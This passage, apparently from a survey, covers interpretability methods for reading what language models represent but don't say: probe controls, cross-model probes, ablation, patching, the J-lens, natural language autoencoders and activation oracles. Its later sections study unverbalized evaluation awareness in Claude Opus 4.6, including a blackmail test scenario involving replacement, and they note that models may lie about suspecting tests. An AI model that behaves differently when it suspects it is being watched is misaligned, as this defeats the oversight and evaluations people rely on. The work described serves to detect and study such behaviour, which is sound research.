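*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model. The probe may have memorised its examples or relied on words in the text that reveal the answer. Activations from any other competent model might have worked as well. Even if none of this is true, the model may not use the information. Researchers have a check for each of these possibilities.

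### Random labels

A sufficiently powerful probe can learn almost anything from activations that preserve the input. To measure how much a probe learns by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it a second task with meaningless labels. Their real task was to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. The only way to learn these labels is to memorise them word by word. They defined

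selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one, but it is also much better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

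*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't cleanly separate their effects.

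The check works best when the random labels preserve the shortcut researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful from failed internal states taken from a model's written reasoning. Success rates varied with a state's position in the text, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes relied on more than position.

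### A baseline that sees only the text

Random labels can't reveal whether the wording of the input gave the property away. For that, researchers train a classifier on the text alone, or on the model's input embeddings, as Kumar and colleagues did in their study of advice. Subtracting its score from the probe's gives a rough idea of what the model's processing adds. But two methods can have the same score and succeed on different examples. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead measures what the activations add to the baseline:

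added information = performance(baseline and activations together) − performance(baseline alone)

Requests with misleading wording are a harder test. The probes in *Structured but Silent* still beat the text classifiers on these requests, but the margin depended on the label. When the wording was misleading about whether a request changes the world, Llama's probe was right 97% of the time, 18 points ahead of the best text classifier. On the labels for outside information and processing, it scored only 73% and 67%, leading by 8 and 11 points. The probes therefore also depend on wording to some extent.

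The wording of the training examples can matter more than the model. To measure evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition of being tested, researchers commonly compute a direction by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and used all 36 pairs with identical tasks. Directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Directions from different wordings had an average similarity of only 0.37.

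Previous studies had disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Noël could produce either answer across four sizes of Qwen2.5 by changing the wording. The correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each wording gave a similar trend on separate halves of the test items. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores.

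Another flaw in the standard test set is that format alone largely separates its "testing" items, which are synthetic multiple-choice questions, from its "deployment" items, which are real user requests. Directions that Noël built to carry no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. Noël concludes that a direction from one pair of prompts can't support comparisons between models, not that models fail to notice tests. Averaging over many prompt wordings would help, unlike adding more test items.

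### A probe on a different model

A probe on a model's activations can predict whether that model will answer a question correctly without showing that the model represents its own ability to answer. The probe may only be detecting that some questions are hard for everyone, which another model's activations could also reveal.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's own activations predict its success on a question better than other models' activations do. For each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they trained one probe on the model's own activations while it read the question, and other probes on the activations that the same question produced in different models. In mathematics, the outside probes did as well as the model's own. On factual questions, only Gemma's own probe had a real advantage, and Gemma's activations were also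 unusually good at predicting the other models' success.

The outside probe could match the model's own even if each model has private information about itself, because the two models usually succeed or fail on the same questions. They did so on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so activations showing that Llama will fail are usually a good guide to whether Qwen will fail. Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

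On those questions, a model's own probe had a statistically significant advantage for all three models on all three factual datasets. It had none in mathematics. The factual advantage was about 5%, calculated as

(AUC of own probe − AUC of best outside probe) / (1 − AUC of best outside probe)

This is the model's advantage over the best outside probe, divided by the gap between that probe's AUC and a perfect score. The raw differences in AUC were only about 0.02 to 0.03. When the researchers added a larger Qwen model as another outside model, Gemma's advantage on one trivia dataset was 0.034, or 6.8% by this formula. Those two figures imply an AUC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and about 0.53 for Gemma's own, both close to guessing.

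The test also favours the model's own probe. When two models disagree, any information in the outside model's activations about its own success leads the outside probe towards the wrong prediction. This could inflate the 5%, but only if activations carry some model-specific information. It also makes the mathematics result more convincing, because the outside probes did about as well despite this disadvantage. The factual advantage was near zero in early layers and grew between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way up the network, which would make sense if it reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact.

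Claims about self-knowledge look weaker without this check. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) probed a model after it had written four tokens of reasoning to predict whether its answer to a mathematics problem would be correct. The probe's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.59 for a baseline that used text length and the model's uncertainty about the next token. David interprets this as early self-assessment. But the problems were a mixture of easy ones, which Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the time, and hard ones, which it solved 32% of the time, so recognising the easy ones would be enough to predict success fairly well. Within the two groups, the AUC fell to 0.77 and 0.72, and an outside model might have matched those figures.

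How much this check matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model has detected a forged document, a second model may well have detected it too, and that isn't evidence against the claim. The comparison is still a useful warning that the probe itself may be detecting the forgery, from clues that any model's activations preserve.

### Facts a model can rank but not produce

Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe had a 40% advantage in ranking correct answers above wrong ones, which is the best-known evidence that models encode facts they don't express. Ranking the answers to one question is a stricter test than labelling separate statements true or false, because a model may represent that an answer is wrong, or that it is unsure, without encoding the right answer.

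The questions covered spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. To train the probe, the researchers chose questions for which the model's most likely answer was correct, and paired that answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They did this so that the probe would learn to tell correct answers from wrong ones in cases where the model probably knew the difference.

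For 56% of the test questions, none of 1,000 sampled answers was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of all questions. The 7.2% reported earlier comes from a stricter count.

A probe could have learned to prefer answers the model was likely to give, since all its correct training examples were likely answers, but this can't explain the 9% because the model practically never gave the added answers. Chance is harder to rule out without knowing how many wrong answers each question had. The Volvo question had four, and a random ordering would put one correct answer above four wrong ones a fifth of the time. Ranking a correct answer above dozens of wrong ones would be much stronger evidence.

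Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, which raised accuracy from 21.2% for the model's default answer to 23.7%. The practical benefit was small, since taking the most common answer gave 22.0%. When the candidates always included the correct answer, the probe chose it 32.0% of the time. Methods that rely on sampling therefore miss many of the correct answers that the probe can recognise.

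This study did not include a comparison with a probe trained on another model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* suggests that such a probe might account for some of the gap, although the two studies measure different things. Predicting success from a question depends largely on the question's difficulty, while ranking several answers to the same question requires information about the answers.

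### Does the model use it?

A successful probe can read information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a parallel from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode the category of a viewed object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

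The simplest way to test for use is to remove the probe's direction from every activation. If *ŵ* is that direction scaled to length one, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*ŵ*)*ŵ*

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing a direction from a model's activations can leave the information in place. After removing the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations, and it recovered the original accuracy. In one model, the probe scored 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after it. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the model needed the information from whether its performance drops after the removal.

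A two-number activation shows how this can happen. Suppose a network stores the same value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, *y*), so a new probe can read the second. Performance collapses if later layers read the first copy but doesn't change if they read the second, even though the activation encodes *y* in both cases.

A better test is to fit a probe, remove its direction, and fit another to what remains, repeating until no linear probe beats chance. Researchers then run the model with all of those directions removed and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

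Jiang tried this on small networks trained for tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. On two such tasks, removing a single direction had reduced performance by at most about 5%. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random directions eliminated no more than 4%. In one training run, however, the network still solved the task after the information had become unreadable at that layer. The removal was often incomplete, and information encoded nonlinearly could survive it. These figures may not carry over to a chatbot's suspicions.

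Patching replaces an activation instead of deleting part of it. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in the relevant respect, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and measure how far the output moves:

recovery = (patched score − second run's score) / (first run's score − second run's score)

A recovery close to 1 means the copied activation is enough to produce the first run's output. In one of Jiang's experiments, patching layer 22 of a 24-layer model gave a recovery of about 0.98, even though removing any single direction there had almost no effect. A high recovery is unsurprising so close to the output. A whole activation also carries much more than the property of interest, so a careful study would copy activations between inputs that differ in other ways as well.

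Researchers could run the model on genuine and forged versions of the same document, then copy activations from the forged run into the genuine one. If the Assistant then relied less on the genuine document, and copying activations from a run with an unrelated edit had no such effect, this would be good evidence that the network uses its assessment of the document. Choo and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues both leave such experiments to future work, so their results show only that the content is encoded.

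Interventions can also mislead, because when researchers switch off attention heads, later parts of the network can partly compensate, which makes the heads look less important than they were. Hu and colleagues compare this with zebra finches, whose song breaks down when researchers briefly silence one brain region but recovers after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a component is supposed to do, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

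### Whether readable information is a representation

Many machine-learning researchers call any activation a representation of whatever they can read from it, but philosophers usually require more. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which researchers use the word. At the first, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The second requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. The third requires that the system actually use it. The paper treats the levels as suited to different research projects and does not rank them.

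A successful linear probe is typical evidence for the second level. Yetman explains why the probe should be simple by comparing it to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too. Likewise, if a small linear probe can extract some information, the much larger network probably can. A failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent, because the network may be able to extract what the probe can't.

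Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for a state *R* in a system to represent a feature *z*.

- *R* carries information about *z*, which means that knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *z*. In symbols, H(*z*) − H(*z* | *R*) > 0, where H measures uncertainty.
- The system can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables behaviour related to *z* that holds up when circumstances change slightly.
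- *R* plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A street map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone uses it to navigate. The map also carries information about the ink used to print it, but no one uses that information to navigate, so the map doesn't represent the ink. Probes provide evidence about the first two conditions, but testing the others requires interventions.

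*Readout Representation* (2025) defends a more permissive view, defining what neural activity represents by what can be recovered from it. This definition is practical because researchers can compute what is represented without first settling how the system works. But almost everything in the input then counts as represented, including details the network does not use.

For beliefs, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that a state can meet to different degrees. They are accuracy on matters where the model should be right; coherence, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out as probable; uniformity, meaning that the same internal format works across subjects; and use, meaning that the state guides what the model does. The truth probes that failed on negated statements were accurate in familiar cases but did badly on uniformity. Coherence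 is easy to satisfy by accident, because many structures in a network may come close to following the rules of probability.

The choice of definition matters for unspoken suspicions because a suspicion can be wrong. Suppose a network's "forged" direction is active on a genuine document. On the purely informational view, this only makes the direction a less reliable sign of forgery, and there is no basis for calling it a mistake. But if the network also treats the document as a forgery, for example by leaving it out of the reply, it makes sense to say that the network has misjudged it.

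## Reading activations without knowing what to look for

Researchers can only train a probe for a property they have already thought of. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Researchers found the explanation with a method that turns activations into text. Roughly, the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which nobody had a reason to build a probe for.

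The two main methods of this kind are the J-lens, which lists words, and the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which writes a few sentences. Both produce readable output for any activation, even one that holds nothing interesting, so the main difficulty is deciding how much of the output to believe.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose researchers change a token's activation in the middle of the network. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations of that token and later ones. If the change is small, each shift is approximately the change multiplied by a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. The fixed matrix at the top of the network, *W*_U, then converts the shift into a change in the score of every word in the vocabulary.

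On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with whatever this prompt happens to do with it. If a prompt asks for the opposite of a word, an activation that stands for heat may push the model towards "cold". To isolate the general tendency, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes an average:

*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*]

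Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the activation at layer ℓ for token *t*, and *h*_final,*t*′ is the activation at the top of the network for the same token or a later one. The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pre-training text. Averaging mostly cancels effects that depend on one prompt and leaves what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

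To read an activation *h*, researchers compute

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*_U · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and softmax turns scores into probabilities. They then sort the vocabulary by probability and look at the top few words. Each word also gets its own direction at each layer (a row of *W*_U *J*_ℓ), which they can use for steering.

An older method, the logit lens, applies *W*_U directly to activations from the middle layers, as if every layer stored information in the same format. Another option is to fit a regression that predicts the final activation from an earlier one, but it also learns what the model usually represents next. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off much further processing, so it should better reflect what the activation holds at that point.

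In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, but the model only counted. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens output was mostly noise. In the middle layers, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which tracked the model's progress, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, it listed the next word of the model's output instead.

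A full readout gives a list of words for every token at every layer. A document of a few thousand tokens can produce a hundred thousand lists, and a word like "fraud" may well appear in one of them by chance or because the topic suggests it. The lens is therefore good for suggesting hypotheses but much weaker for confirming them. To measure the expression gap with it, researchers would have to choose the words, the layers and a threshold before looking, and run the same search on control texts.

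The best evidence that the listed words affect the model's answers comes from swapping them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", a word that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to those for China.

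The researchers found that, in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answers directly. This is good evidence that the model uses the listed concept as a step in these tasks. If the swap worked only because the directions for France and Paris overlap, so that it pushed the answer itself, swapping the answers directly should have worked at least as well in the same layers. Showing that the model uses a concept such as "fake", read beside a search result, would require a separate intervention.

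### Content the lens can't find

The lens identifies directions by their effect on words, so it can only find content that can be put into words. The researchers call the part of activation space that it covers the J-space. The vocabulary has more words than an activation has numbers, so unrestricted mixtures of word directions could produce any activation. The researchers therefore allow only a few directions at a time, with no negative weights. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) gives the limit as 25 directions. Anthropic estimates that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude.

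In another swap, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude answered French when asked to name the language, and switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when its task was to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish. So the network also encodes the language outside the J-space and uses that encoding to write. If a J-lens search finds nothing, the content may still be there and affect what the model does.

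When the researchers removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text, Claude could still write fluently, classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

The restriction helps when measuring unspoken content, because J-lens content is at least in a format the model can turn into words, whereas a probe can succeed by reading a statistical trace that the Assistant could never have reported. But because the lens averages over contexts, it can't show that the Assistant would answer honestly if asked in a given conversation.

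The basic lens also handles only single tokens, so a suspicion of prompt injection can appear as "injection" but never as "prompt injection". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the lens to phrases by deriving a direction from the text of a candidate phrase and scoring how well the activation supports that phrase. This makes the method less open-ended, because a person or another system has to supply the candidates.

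The lens works better on some models than on others. On the two smallest versions of the 2019 model GPT-2, it recovers the model's next word less well than the logit lens at every layer but one. It also does worse on the next five words, where averaging over future tokens ought to help. But the comparison averaged over at most 150 text sequences, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. On a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, 25 prompts were enough to reproduce several of the original findings. Still, anyone applying the lens to a new model should first test it on problems whose intermediate steps they already know.

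### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models as a pair. The *verbalizer* writes a description of an activation, and the *reconstructor* is trained to reproduce the activation from that description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation.

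The verbalizer has the same architecture as the model under study, the target. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token in that prompt. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's lower layers, up to the layer the activation came from, with one extra linear step at the end. For an activation *h* and a description *z*, training minimises

*L* = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

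where AR(*z*) is the reconstruction and all activations have length one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those with the smallest reconstruction error.

Starting from plain copies of the target didn't work, because a model that has never received an activation as input produces nonsense about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off texts at random points, ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there, and train both halves on the answers. These answers are guesses, because Claude sees only the text and not the activation.

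They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The warm start gives about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the two halves could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

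The Russian replies show how the method can be useful. NLA descriptions of the user's English message mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and even before the message mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to switch to and almost never any other. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with replies still in the original language.

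Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description could change what the model does. In one test, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the better choice, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. The effect is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

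NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* answers questions about an activation, whereas an NLA writes whatever description it has learned to write. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on varied questions. The oracles could recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model, such as facts about a person's life, even when the input did not contain it. Asking questions suits a researcher with a specific suspicion, but a question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores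 by about 10%, and that one oracle explained a reply about electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists vagueness as another common fault and tries to reduce these problems with better training conversations and activations from several layers. A negative answer can also be wrong, because an activation can contain a concept that the oracle has not learned to put into words (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

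### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, which researchers call confabulations. The verbalizer's description of a two-line poem about a carrot included the quote "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and checked them against the text the target model was reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description of a Qwen activation gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

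The same descriptions still carried a lot of information. A judge who saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. The count of unsupported claims also somewhat overstates the NLAs' errors, because a correct report of an unspoken suspicion would have no support in the text.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training can reward false descriptions because reconstruction only requires a description to single out the right activation. A nickname can likewise pick out one person in a room and still describe them badly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were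 better at classifying the same activations.

Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* They asked Claude to fill the warm-start descriptions with false statements, then trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained NLA, even though 99.3% of its claims were false. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions quoted the last token correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. A high FVE therefore does not show that the rest of the description is true.

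The normal NLA was not much better, and its share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and, like Zhang and Turner, saw confabulation rise as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. Model size may explain the difference, but nobody has yet run the comparison that would settle this.

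Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss itself. If *μ*(*z*) is the average of all the activations that fit description *z*, the lowest expected error any reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖

The reward takes into account only the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly rules out up and down leaves left and right, which average to zero, as all four directions do. The description is more informative but earns no more reward. The alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. In the example, knowing that the activation points left or right now helps. The table shows the share of claims that the text didn't support.

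| Target model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81% | 73% |

Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful for answering questions about the text. Most of their claims were still unsupported.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not take individual claims in the descriptions at face value, and they trust themes over details. Zhang and Turner report that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims that named an entity and 24% for claims that gave a specific detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, since these are more often true. Researchers should also check what they can against the original text and confirm anything important by another method. Deleting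 true claims from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true.

All these rules come from claims about the text that people can check, but researchers then apply them to uncheckable claims about what the model is thinking. Repetition in particular could mislead, because a verbalizer that tends to mention some theme would also mention it at many neighbouring tokens.

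### Reading the model or rereading the prompt

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the target, because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model. It could use the activation to work out roughly what text the target was reading, then comment on that text from its own knowledge. Someone with the prompt could do the same without any activations.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods, Patchscopes and LIT, for this problem. Earlier work had evaluated both on questions such as which currency a country uses, with the country's name in the target's input. Li and colleagues gave the same language model the input and the question, but no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline and LIT both scored 64% on average, while Patchscopes scored 38%. They also trained a model to reconstruct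 the input from the activations. Answering the questions from the reconstructed text worked as well as LIT on most tasks.

They then created a case where the prompt was not enough to answer the questions. They trained a target model on biographies of invented people and asked the verbalizer about those people. When the facts fit the associations of the names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, LIT's score fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was apparently guessing from the names.

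When the verbalizer was given knowledge that the target lacked, it reported some of that knowledge as if it came from the target's activations. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, even though the target's activations should not have contained the answers. These scores are slightly weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they appear, because each question had at most ten possible answers and guessing would get some of them right.

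Another possible cause of the failures is that the activations didn't hold the facts in an accessible form at the layers the methods read. A linear probe trained on a related set of invented people scored only 18% to 38%. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, which had more varied training, did recover facts that fine-tuning had added. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word but never say it, and the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Text inversion alone can't easily explain that result, unless the hints gave the word away. So verbalizers can report things that are not in the prompt, but a researcher can't assume that a particular description does.

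Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't rule out text inversion, because a language model with the full input would probably do well on all of them. The NLA's descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. Many of the inputs are too long to copy in full, since a description has fewer than 500 tokens, but the NLA doesn't need a full copy to recognise a famous benchmark.

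### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

This problem matters most for the best-known use of NLAs, measuring how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, the model chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned in its reasoning that this might be a test. The NLA's descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

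To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and generated a description for each token. An automated grader decided whether each description referred to a test or benchmark. If at least one of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. A separate grader looked for awareness that the model had put into words.

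The grader had to distinguish recognizing a test from recognizing a subject. A mention of a "GPQA-style question" counted as recognizing a test because GPQA is a well-known set of science questions for testing AI, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not.

For comparison, the researchers applied the same procedure to 50 transcripts of real use, in which Anthropic staff worked with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Two (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat 4% as the approximate noise floor. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

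NLA-measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never expressed awareness. According to Anthropic, the NLA-measured rate was 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while programming, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

A threshold of 5% is barely above the noise floor, and two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The count of 10 evaluations is therefore less reliable than the result for SWE-bench Verified, which is well above that range.

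In the blackmail test, the only evaluation where the model expressed awareness more than 5% of the time, the NLA instead found less awareness than the model expressed. This is partly because the responses ran to thousands of tokens, and a random sample of 50 could easily miss the sentence about a test. But even at tokens right next to such a sentence, the NLA's descriptions didn't mention a test. The NLA can therefore miss awareness that the model is expressing at that moment, so a low score is poor evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test.

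Because nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested, the researchers made three changes that should raise or lower that belief, and checked whether the NLA's measurements rose or fell accordingly.

- **Evaluation or deployment.** The model should suspect a test more often in a test than in real use. The measurements were generally higher on evaluations, as described above.
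- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction from the difference between a prompt announcing a test and a matched control, then added it to the activations or subtracted it at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it. This held even for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two question sets where the model expressed no awareness.
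- **Realism edits.** Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look more natural. One multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was lower or unchanged on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results fit the claim that NLAs detect unspoken awareness, but text inversion could explain two of them. A verbalizer that reconstructed part of the prompt and itself recognised a benchmark would also mention tests more often on evaluations than in real use, and less often after the prompts became more realistic. The steering result is harder to explain this way because the researchers changed the activations directly. But they added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may partly have read back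 what they had added. A baseline like Li and colleagues' would help. Researchers could give a language model the text around each of the 50 tokens, ask for a description, and count how often it mentions a test.

The scores are also only useful for comparisons, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress. A rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 26% of the time. The figure depends heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. If each description had the same independent chance *f* of mentioning a test, the share of transcripts counted as aware would be

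1 − (1 − *f*)⁵⁰

A score of 26% would then require only about one description in 170 to mention a test. With 500 tokens per transcript, the same *f* would give a score of about 95%. These figures are rough because descriptions from the same transcript are not independent, but they show why scores are comparable only when they are based on the same number of tokens per transcript. For the same reason, subtracting the rate of expressed awareness from an NLA score doesn't give a meaningful expression gap.

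An easier alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute did this. When asked, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.5, while the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. But the question may lead the model to combine clues it had not combined before, and a deceptive model could lie. An NLA does not rely on the model's honesty, but its accuracy on this task is unproven. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, but they trained a model to mark the tests it recognises and found that neither probes, the J-lens nor activation oracles could reliably predict the mark.

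## Comparing a model with its own base version

When researchers find that an assistant model represents something the Assistant doesn't say, they can't tell from that model alone where it came from. The network may have learned it in pre-training, in which case post-training only taught the Assistant to leave it out, or post-training may have put it there. Running the base model on the same text helps distinguish these cases. It can also reveal content that post-training weakened or removed, which measurements on the finished model would miss.

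| What happened | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
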